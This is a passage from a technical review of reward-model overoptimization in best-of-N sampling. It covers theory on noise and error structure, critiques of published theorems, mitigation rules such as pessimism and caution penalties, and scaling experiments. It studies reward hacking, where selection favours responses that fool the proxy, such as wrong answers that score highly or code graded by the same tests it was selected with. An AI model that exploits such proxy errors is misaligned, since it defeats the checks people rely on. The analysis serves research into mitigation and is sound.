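As N grows, best-of-N accuracy approaches 100% with normal noise, levels off at 83% with Laplace noise, and returns to its starting value of 40% with Cauchy noise. Heavy-tailed independent error can therefore undo all the benefit of selection. In the limit, it cannot make selection worse than random choice, so a curve that ends well below its starting point needs another explanation.

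Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores. They used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. A smaller reward model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The true rewards were unknown, so the error in the scores could be tested only indirectly, but it would be unusual for a light-tailed score to have a heavy-tailed error.

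They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, and the model's probability of producing it was around $e^{-1340}$, so best-of-N would never find it. Heavy tails are a possible cause of a falling curve, but there is little sign of them in the models tested.

### Errors that depend on the response

The remaining assumption, independence, usually fails because the size or direction of the reward model's error depends on the kind of response it is scoring. This dependence can make the curve fall even if every error has light tails.

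A reward model might, for instance, score wrong answers less consistently, since they come in more varieties than right ones. If the average scores stay at 2 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, with normal noise, but the wrong ones have twice the standard deviation, then 72% of responses scoring 2.7 are correct, compared with 25% at a score of 5 and 4% at 6. About 0.4% of all responses score above 5, and only 13% of those are correct. A sample of 512 contains at least one such response 89% of the time. Wrong answers get most of the top scores because their scores vary more, even though the reward model has no bias for or against either group.

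Kwa and colleagues make the same point with a continuous true reward, normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error has variance 4 for middling responses, whose true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. If the errors were light-tailed and independent of true reward, selection would push true reward up without limit. Here the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues say that true reward returns to 0 in the limit, but the correct value is 1, because the better middling responses need a smaller error to reach a given score. Either value supports the conclusion that unbiased errors with light tails do not guarantee continued improvement.

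Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline in their fitted curve to come from a more systematic kind of error, which they call extremal Goodhart. A reward model learns from a particular distribution of responses, and selection favours responses from outside it. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model may learn that length is good in general. Selection will then favour answers longer than any in the training data, even though the extra length no longer helps. They did not test this explanation by separating familiar responses from unfamiliar ones.

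A riddle from their experiments, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", gives an idea of what selection can find. These are the reward model's picks as N grew:

| N | Pick | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
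| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado answer has a far higher proxy score than the correct answer, and it stayed the pick from N = 100 to N = 1,000. The gold score then recovered. This is a single set of samples, so luck plays a large part. The smooth decline in Gao and colleagues' results appears only after averaging over many questions.

Yu and colleagues give much the same explanation for mathematics problems, and their method for preventing the fall offers some evidence for it. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the generator, so a large prediction error indicates that a response is unusual. They subtracted a multiple of this error from each response's score, which reduced the drop from peak to final accuracy on GSM8K from 7.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

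The result fits the idea that the reward model fails on unusual responses, but it could also arise because typical answers to these problems are more likely to be correct. When Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model's score and picked the most typical response, accuracy peaked at 81.3%, above the 79.3% peak for the reward model alone. A preference for typical responses would therefore help even if the reward model's errors had nothing to do with unusual responses.

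### How many times the curve can turn

Whatever the cause, a tester who sees accuracy start to fall would like to know whether it will go on falling. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem about this. They assume that all scores differ, so that quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1, and that stronger selection shifts weight steadily towards higher quantiles. Formally, they require two conditions:

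- For any two values of N, the ratio of the density at the larger N to the density at the smaller N increases with $u$.
- The derivative of the log density with respect to N increases with $u$.

Best-of-N meets both conditions: the ratio for $N_2 > N_1$ is proportional to $u^{N_2-N_1}$, and the derivative is $1/N + \log u$. For any bounded, non-negative true reward, they conclude that mean true reward either moves in only one direction or has exactly one turning point. This leaves only the four shapes mentioned earlier.

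They title the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but a steady rise is one of the permitted shapes, so it does not imply that every reward model gets hacked. It is also false as stated. Suppose the correct responses to a problem lie only between quantiles 0.6 and 0.9 and above quantile 0.999. Then

$$A(N) = 0.9^N - 0.6^N + 1 - 0.999^N ,$$

which is 0.30 at N = 1, 0.53 at N = 4, 0.05 at N = 45 and 0.63 at N = 1,000. The curve rises, falls and rises again, although the true reward is bounded and non-negative.

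The proof relies on a result by the mathematician Samuel Karlin, which limits how often an average can change sign as its weights shift. That result requires the averaged function to stay the same, but Khalaf and colleagues apply it to a function that changes with N. A small change repairs the argument. If $a(u)$ is smooth, integration by parts gives

$$A'(N) = \int_0^1 a'(u)\,(-\ln u)\, u^N\, du .$$

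The function $a'(u)(-\ln u)$ now does not depend on N, so Karlin's result applies and the best-of-N curve has no more turning points than $a(u)$. The original conclusion therefore holds if accuracy changes direction at most once as the score increases, which is plausible for many problems but needs checking.

Khalaf and colleagues also use the slope of $a(u)$ at the two ends of the score range to tell the four shapes apart. The slope at the top determines the direction of the curve at very large N, but the direction at N = 1 depends on how $a(u)$ changes across the whole score range, not just on the slope at the bottom. For example, if $a(u)$ climbs from 0.5 to 0.6 over the lowest tenth of scores and then declines steadily to 0, it meets their condition for a rise and fall, but the curve falls from the start.

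Averaging over problems creates more turning points. The two groups of correct responses in the counterexample could instead belong to different problems, with half the problems having correct responses only between quantiles 0.6 and 0.9, and the other half only above 0.999. Each problem's curve would then have at most one turning point, but the average over problems would still turn twice, because it is half the earlier curve, with accuracies of 0.15, 0.27, 0.03 and 0.32 at the same four values of N. A benchmark with more kinds of problems could produce more turns. This matters for any method that looks for a single peak, including Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune.

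### Coverage against reward-model error

Computing the quantile integral requires knowing $a(u)$, which nobody knows in advance. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds how much best-of-N can lose, using two summary quantities.

The first quantity is the mean squared error of the reward model, $\varepsilon^2$, which is the average of (proxy reward − true reward)² over the generator's responses. The second is coverage, which compares the generator with an ideal policy $\pi^*$:

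$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the generator's probability of response $y$. A large $C$ means poor coverage. Suppose the ideal policy samples from the generator until it gets a correct answer. If a share $p$ of responses is correct, then $C = 1/p$, so $C$ is 2.5 on a problem the generator solves 40% of the time and 100 on one it solves 1% of the time.

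For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected true reward of best-of-N falls short of the ideal policy's by at most a constant times

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

provided N is at least a constant times $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the ideal policy's. The second term grows, and it comes from a simple fact about best-of-N. Selection can multiply the probability of any response by at most N, since the density $Nu^{N-1}$ never exceeds N. The mean squared error on selected responses is therefore at most N times the mean squared error on ordinary ones, and its square root limits the average overestimate.

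Ignoring the logarithm, the two terms balance when N is roughly proportional to $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, and the bound on the loss is then proportional to $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by eight would raise the best N about fourfold and cut the bound to about a quarter.

In the example with 0.2% top-ranked errors, suppose ordinary errors score 0, correct answers score just below 1 and the top-ranked errors score 1. Then $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.002, and the bound $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ is 0.15 at N = 11, 0.36 at N = 64 and 1.01 at N = 512. The actual shortfalls from perfect accuracy are 0.025, 0.12 and 0.64. The bound grows with N, as the shortfall does, but it is loose, and by N = 512 it exceeds 1, the largest possible shortfall.

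Accuracy can keep rising even as the bound grows. For example, a reward model might give correct answers scores near 0.6 and wrong answers scores near 0.5, and always rank the correct ones higher. With 40% correct responses, $\varepsilon^2$ is about 0.21, and $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ passes 1 at N = 5. Accuracy still rises towards 100% as N increases, because best-of-N uses only the ranking, which is perfect here. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative.

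They prove that the growing term cannot be removed in general. For any permitted $\varepsilon$ and any large enough N, they construct a generator, a reward model and a true reward for which best-of-N loses about $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. This worst-case result shows that a small average error cannot guarantee safety at large N, but accuracy may never fall with a particular reward model.

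### A rule that limits selection

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to N having two jobs. A larger N is the only way to find better candidates, but it also increases how strongly the rule favours the top score. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two with a second parameter, $\beta$. It aims to return each response with probability

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

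where $\hat r(y)$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The procedure is as follows.

1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ for which the weights $\max\{0, (\hat r(y)-\lambda)/\beta\}$ average 1 over the sample.
3. Go through a set of N responses in turn and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.
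4. If none is accepted, return one extra response from the generator.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same N responses for steps 2 and 3. In at least some of these experiments, they returned the best-of-N pick if step 3 accepted none of the responses.

The rule can multiply a response's probability by at most about $1/\beta$, whatever N is, while best-of-N can multiply it by N. Once N is large enough for the procedure to work well, further samples have little effect. The target distribution maximises expected proxy reward minus $\beta$ times its chi-squared divergence (a measure of distance between distributions) from the generator. A penalty on KL divergence would instead give weights proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$, which can be so uneven that the procedure would need a number of samples exponential in $1/\beta$.

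To see the effect of $\beta$, take the same example again and give ordinary errors a score of 0, correct answers 0.9 and top-ranked errors 1. With plenty of samples, the rule would have these accuracies:

| $\beta$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 99% | 98% | 80% | 0% |

With a large $\beta$, the rule is close to random choice, and with a very small one, it picks only top-ranked errors. Across a wide range in between, it equals or beats best-of-N's peak accuracy of 97.5%, and it keeps that accuracy at N = 512, where best-of-N is down to 36%. Unlike best-of-N, the rule depends on the scores themselves, not just their order, so rescaling the scores without changing $\beta$ would change the result.

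Huang and colleagues prove that, with the ideal $\beta$, the loss is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. In the worst case, no rule of this general type can improve on that bound by more than a constant factor. But the ideal $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which are usually unknown, so in practice a tester has to tune $\beta$ against true reward. They also describe the rule as "scaling-monotonic", meaning that accuracy may still decline as N grows but cannot drop below a guaranteed level.

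Huang and colleagues compared the two rules at N = 8,192, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, as the generator. On GSM8K with a weak reward model, best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the unselected model, while the new rule raised it by 0.9%, a gain about as large as its margin of error. With the largest reward model tested, best-of-N improved accuracy by 13.1% and the new rule by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the new rule, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ for each case but kept N fixed at a very large value.

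They attribute the small differences to the tasks having only right and wrong answers. The rule's theoretical advantage depends on the ideal policy favouring some responses much more strongly than others, relative to the generator. If every correct answer is equally good, the ideal policy raises all their probabilities by the same factor, $1/p$, and best-of-N is already close to optimal when N is well chosen. Yu and colleagues object that the rule is too conservative, because it penalises every departure from the generator's usual responses in the same way, including departures that the reward model scores correctly.

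## What the main experiments found

In several experiments with answer keys, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. Gold reward also rose and then fell in simulated experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human judges. The experiments with answer keys are more direct evidence, but the simulated ones let researchers change the reward model's size or training data while keeping everything else fixed.

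### A verifier for grade-school mathematics

An early case comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, a dataset of about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues built a verifier using 6-billion-parameter models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

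1. Fine-tune one model, the generator, for two passes over the training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and mark each by its final answer, for about 750,000 marked solutions in all.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, for one pass to predict whether a solution is correct.

They stopped training the generator after two passes because its solutions became too similar beyond that point. More passes kept improving its accuracy on a single guess but lowered the share of problems with at least one right answer among 100 guesses. That share is the oracle curve at N = 100, and it limits how many problems a verifier can get right by choosing among those guesses.

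On the test problems, accuracy improved up to N = 400 and then started to decline. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier eventually outweighs the benefit of a wider search. They used N = 100 for most of their tests because it captured most of the gain with a modest amount of compute. They don't state how far accuracy fell after the peak.

The verifier was trained on 100 solutions per problem, but the search sampled many more. If one in 1,000 solutions to a problem contains a particular mistake, that mistake has a 10% chance of appearing among 100 samples and a 96% chance among 3,200. A large search therefore turns up mistakes that are rare in the training data, although that data may include similar mistakes on other problems.

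Cobbe and colleagues also tried letting several of the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 samples, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. Voting helps if the wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly are rare and give different answers, because correct solutions just below them can then outvote the few at the top.

A small experiment with classifiers on harder problems, from MATH, found a similar pattern. Accuracy on 1,000 new problems often rose and then fell as N grew. The generators included a weak 1.6-billion-parameter model. The classifiers had trained on the same kinds of problems and solutions that they scored, so accuracy can fall even without an obvious mismatch between training and use.

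### One reward model on three benchmarks

Yu and colleagues give more detailed numbers. They generated answers with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and scored them mainly with OASST, a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They sampled at temperature 1 and doubled N repeatedly from 1 to 512. They tested on GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks, mostly not mathematical).

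| Benchmark | Peak accuracy (%) | Accuracy at N = 512 (%) | Share of peak accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 10% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 26% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 90% |

OASST was not an especially bad choice of reward model. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues also tested two recent Skywork-Reward-V2 models of comparable size, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. Both curves rose and then fell, and OASST performed better than either model.

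The 95% margins on these accuracies range from 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points, so the falls are larger than the reported noise, but the margins come from only three bootstrap runs. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which compares reward models trained on final answers with ones trained on individual steps, instead shows the variance across many subsamples drawn from the 1,860 solutions per problem, for N up to 1,000. If N were closer to 1,860, the subsamples would share most of their solutions and would agree with each other even if the result were noisy.

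The 1.7% score on BIG-Bench Hard is hard to take at face value, because many of the tasks offer a short list of options and guessing would score far more. Yu and colleagues think that on problems much harder than its training data, the reward model falls back on surface features and picks responses that only look well reasoned. That could explain a fall to the level of guessing, but a fall to almost zero suggests that many of the selected responses did not give an answer in the form the marking program expected, in which case the curve partly measures formatting.

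Format may matter on the easier problems too. Yu and colleagues remark that most responses to these problems contain the right answer, but not all follow the required format. If a reward model gives higher scores to long, conversational responses, accuracy can fall even though the reasoning in the selected responses is no worse.

### The caution penalty

Yu and colleagues call their penalty on unusual responses "caution". It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning idea in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching states that a second network predicts badly. Caution instead subtracts points from badly predicted responses.

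For prompt $x$ and response $y$, let $T(x,y)$ be the internal features that the reward model computes in its first ten layers, and let $P(x,y)$ be the second network's prediction of them. The rule picks the response with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y), \qquad \alpha(x,y) = \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second network learned from at most 5,000 examples, which were the generator's own responses to GSM8K training problems, and its training needed no answer key.

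Yu and colleagues rescaled both $\hat r$ and $\alpha$ to mean 0 and variance 1 so that $\lambda$ would have a consistent meaning. In their results, though, $\lambda = 1$ means selecting by the penalty alone, which does not follow from this formula. They presumably tested a weighted average, with weight $1-\lambda$ on the proxy reward and $\lambda$ on the penalty.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K as the penalty gets stronger. In the columns for random features, the second network predicts the features of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's.

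| $\lambda$ | N = 512, reward-model features | N = 512, random features | Peak, reward-model features | Peak, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 78.9 | 78.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 79.5 | 78.7 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 78.4 |
| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 | 82.1 | 78.1 |
| 1.0 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 81.3 | 77.0 |

With reward-model features, the penalty raises accuracy at N = 512 by almost ten points and peak accuracy by about three. With random features, it raises accuracy at N = 512 by less than four points and lowers the peak. Which responses count as unusual evidently depends on the features, and the reward model's own features are much better at identifying the responses it scores incorrectly.

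The penalty worked less well with a more accurate predictor. Predictors with an average error of 0.127 on the training task led to peaks of 80.3% and 80.4%, while simpler ones with errors between 0.242 and 0.281 led to peaks between 81.5% and 82.7%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, so the penalty no longer singles them out. This explanation makes sense, but the differences are only one or two points.

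They trained the predictor on GSM8K alone and then applied it to the other two benchmarks:

| Selection rule | MATH-500 peak | MATH-500 at N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard peak | BIG-Bench Hard at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helps on both benchmarks, but the best rule on both ignores the reward model's score. The experiment is therefore better evidence that OASST scored answers poorly on these benchmarks than that a penalty can fix a reward model. A tester who sees this result should probably try another reward model before adjusting the penalty.

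Two of the paper's claims are stronger than its results support. Yu and colleagues say that with caution, accuracy on GSM8K improves steadily with N throughout the range, but in their results it falls from a peak of 82.6% to 81.1% at N = 512. They also report a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this is a relative figure that compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at N = 512. When both are measured at N = 512, caution raises accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%, or 9.6 percentage points.

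They add a theorem for a simplified setting, in which responses are normally distributed vectors and the true and proxy rewards are linear functions that agree in some directions and differ in others. Under suitable conditions, caution's advantage in true reward grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$. However, this setting does not reproduce the rise and then fall in true reward that caution is meant to prevent. With ordinary best-of-N, true reward in this model is a constant times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, so as N grows it can only rise throughout, fall throughout or stay flat.

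### A formula for the simulated curve

Gao and colleagues simulated the true reward to get curves smooth enough to fit with a formula. The simulated reward came from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. A 1.2-billion-parameter generator wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs.

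They plotted gold reward against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For small changes to a model, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. The mean gold reward of the selected responses, measured from the generator's average, closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the improvement wears off. Setting the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ to zero puts the peak at

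$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum gold score, but this is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL. They then tested it by running best-of-N up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that its predictions were accurate. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing data, since many curves that agree up to 6 nats would differ at 10. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which at high KL rose more than their fits predicted.

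The formula has a useful consequence for anyone deciding how far to extend a curve. As a share of the gain at the peak, the gain at distance $d$ is

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = 1 - \left(\frac{d-d^*}{d^*}\right)^2 .$$

The gain is back to zero when $d$ is twice $d^*$, which means four times the KL divergence. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of N, this can take an enormous number of samples:

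| Peak at N | Share of peak gain left at N = 512 | Share left at N = 60,000 | Gain back to zero at N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −18% | −254% | 335 |
| 64 | 92% | 40% | 890,000 |
| 400 | 99.9% | 83% | 1.3 billion |

A test that stopped at N = 512 could easily miss the decline in a reward model whose curve peaks at N = 64, because the model would still have 92% of its peak gain. Only a curve that peaks at about N = 9 or earlier would lose its whole gain by N = 512.

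These figures apply to gold reward, and accuracy may behave differently. The formula falls without limit, but accuracy cannot go below zero. It also peaks whenever $\beta$ is positive, so it cannot describe a curve that levels off. The formula is an empirical fit to averages over many prompts from one family of models, although Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results in the WebGPT setting.

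The simulation may also understate the problem. The gold model and the proxies all started from GPT-3 models, so they may make some of the same errors. If both overrate the same kind of bad answer, selecting such answers raises the gold reward, and a failure looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models is one reason results from the simulation might not transfer to real settings. They also note that the simulation leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

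### Size of the reward model and the generator

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so gains in gold reward diminished more slowly with further selection. The trend was regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes. Gao and colleagues left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, whose accuracy was barely better than chance and which did not fit the trend.

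Experiments scored against answer keys also suggest that larger reward models are more reliable at large N, though none isolates the effect of size as well. In Huang and colleagues' comparison at N = 8,192, selecting with a weak reward model gave lower GSM8K accuracy than no selection, while the largest reward model still gave a large gain. The reward models that Yu and colleagues tested on GSM8K are all small by current standards.

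The generator's size had less effect on the turning point. Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger generator started with a higher gold reward and gained less from selection, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and therefore at almost the same N. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers had expected the larger generator to peak sooner. They tested only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

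Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately, keeping the number of samples fixed. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They infer that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics to distinguish between solutions from the same generator, instead of checking them thoroughly. A coarse heuristic can work well enough to choose among 100 solutions and still fail on the rare wrong solutions that satisfy it.

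### Amount of training data

Gao and colleagues found that training a reward model on more comparisons generally raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, although the coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Larger proxies did not need substantially fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, but some of OpenAI's other internal results contradicted this finding, so it may be specific to the setup.

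A proxy trained on more comparisons also gets more training steps, which could explain the improvement. Gao and colleagues tested this around the threshold by training a proxy for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons. Loss on held-out comparisons was 0.684, compared with 0.686 after one pass, and gold scores did not improve. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655. Chance is 0.693, so all three proxies were weak, but new data helped more than repetition.

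Cobbe and colleagues likewise found that selection with a verifier gave no benefit when training data was scarce. They think that with few problems, the verifier memorises the right answers before it learns to recognise correct reasoning. Verifiers with 175 billion parameters needed fewer training problems than those with 6 billion before selection beat a generator trained in the ordinary way.

Aouad and colleagues tried to find a formula for the effect of data. Their gold model was based on Llama and had 70 billion parameters, while the generator and the proxies came from the Qwen3 family, so the gold model and the proxies had less in common than in Gao and colleagues' setup. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which covered code, mathematics and other topics raised by users of a public chatbot comparison site.

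For the test, Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, more than a million in total. They computed the best-of-N curve for each proxy and recorded the highest mean gold reward at any N up to 8,192. If $M$ is the number of training comparisons, this peak gain closely followed

$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}.$$

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variance across ten values of $M$. Growth proportional to $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%, and growth proportional to $M$ explained 57.1%. Each extra comparison therefore adds less to the peak than the one before.

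The evidence that the peak grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$ rather than $\log M$ is weaker. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variance for the same proxy, and a statistical test could not distinguish the two. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the tests did favour the square root. The two forms give similar predictions between 600 and 300,000 comparisons but differ greatly beyond that range. To gain the same improvement again, a developer would need about 150 million comparisons if the peak grows with $\log M$, and about 1.2 billion if it grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$.

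It is hard to credit the whole improvement to the number of comparisons, because the numbers of prompts and training updates also increased. Aouad and colleagues took 300 comparisons from each prompt and increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. They also trained for one pass in batches of 600 comparisons, so the proxy with 600 comparisons had a single training update and the one with 300,000 had 500. A proxy might do badly after one update whatever the data, and this experiment has no equivalent of Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes.

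Aouad and colleagues arrived at the formula through a theoretical model in which each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the selection rule may use at most $K$ nats of KL divergence, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}} .$$

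The KL budget and the data each limit the gain. With a KL budget of $K$, no rule can gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even if it knows every true reward. The data impose a second limit because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about any others. On average, at most $2pM$ of these responses are relevant to the prompt, and the expected best of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

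They conclude that the KL budget should grow roughly with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-N, where KL is about $\log N - 1$, this would let a developer increase N as a power of the number of comparisons. Their experiments do not test this advice directly, because the fits are to the height of the peak, not the N at which it occurs. If a proxy's curve was still rising at N = 8,192, the recorded peak would be the last point.

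### Label noise

In practice, reward models learn from noisier labels than those in the simulations above. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model using the gold scores. This changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels.

The peak still rose roughly with the square root of $\log M$, but the fit was looser. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the variance explained fell from 99.2% to 95.1%, and plain $\log M$ explained slightly more, at 95.4%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy, it fell from 98.9% to 96.3%. Aouad and colleagues suggest that it takes more comparisons for the noise to average out and the trend to become clear.

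A third of the labels were changed, but mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where errors do the least harm. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair whose gold scores differ by 1 gets the wrong label 27% of the time, and a pair whose scores differ by 3 gets it only 5% of the time. By contrast, an annotator who consistently prefers longer answers or a confident tone would make errors that more data from the same annotator would not average out.

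The quality of the fit is also weak evidence of how much harm label noise does. With noisy labels, peak gold reward could follow the same trend but be much lower at every $M$, or it could occur at a much smaller $N$. Gao and colleagues had also tried drawing labels at random before settling on noiseless ones, but they mention only that the results were noisier.

### Distance from the training data

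A reward model should be less reliable on responses unlike those it learned from, and Yu and colleagues' results seem to fit this. The share of peak accuracy lost by N = 512 is 10% on GSM8K, 26% on MATH-500, which they describe as out-of-distribution, and 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, which they describe as out-of-domain.

But those descriptions compare each benchmark with GSM8K, the caution predictor's training data, and not with the reward model's own training data. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, answer format and maximum response length, which was 500 tokens for GSM8K and 1,024 for the other two. On a harder benchmark, fewer responses are correct, so a given number of high-scoring wrong responses competes with fewer correct ones. Any of these differences could make the fall steeper.

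A cleaner experiment would keep the problems and the generator fixed and change only what the reward model learned from. The simulated sweeps by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues come closest, but they vary the amount of data and draw every comparison from the generator's own responses. These conditions are about as favourable as a reward model can get, because it judges the same generator it learned from, but gold reward still fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

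### Curves that did not fall

Some curves do not fall within the range tested. One version of the caution penalty used a simplified predictor that shared and updated the reward model's word representations. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 82.2% both at its peak and at N = 512. In another test, on 100 problems with 100 responses each, a ten-layer predictor ended at its peak of 84%, while a two-layer one fell from 79% to 77%. Each percentage point in that test is a single problem, so the comparison between the two predictors is weak.

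Aouad and colleagues also consider a reward model whose score for each response equals the expected true reward, given the comparisons it learned from. Under their assumptions, the mean true reward of the selected responses then equals their mean proxy reward, which cannot decrease as N grows. Limited data would make this curve level off, but not turn down. If mean true reward does fall, the reward model's scores are not the right estimates given its data, and a shortage of data alone cannot explain the fall.

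These experiments are a poor basis for estimating how often reward models in current use produce a falling curve, because most of the researchers set out to study overoptimization and chose conditions in which they could observe it. Yu and colleagues picked OASST partly because it was a strong baseline for demonstrating reward hacking. The proxies in the simulations were deliberately smaller than the gold model, and many learned from very little data. A developer with a large reward model and plenty of comparison data may see no fall at N = 512, and by Gao and colleagues' formula the peak could lie well beyond that.

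## How to tell reward hacking from other causes

The same curve can have several causes. Accuracy can fall because the grading program rejects correct answers, and it can rise even when the reward model gives high scores to bad reasoning.

### A steady rise

If accuracy rises all the way to the largest N tested, the reward model's highest-scoring responses are still right more often than those just below them. Accuracy may still fall at some larger N. The measured rise may also be larger than the real improvement, because a program that checks only final answers gives full credit to a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

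The worst case is selecting programs with a set of unit tests and then grading them with the same tests. Any program that passes then counts as a success, so the curve rises by construction. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, avoided this with HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They selected programs with the original tests and graded them with HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many hidden tests. They point out that grading with the original tests would have hidden the failures they found.

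Many process reward models are poor at catching faulty reasoning in solutions to mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues collected 521 solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first error in a solution. Each had a correct answer but at least one faulty step. The table shows how often some process reward models detected the fault, alongside their best-of-8 accuracy across seven benchmarks.

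| Process reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Faulty solutions detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 64.3 | 3.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2 | 13.9 |
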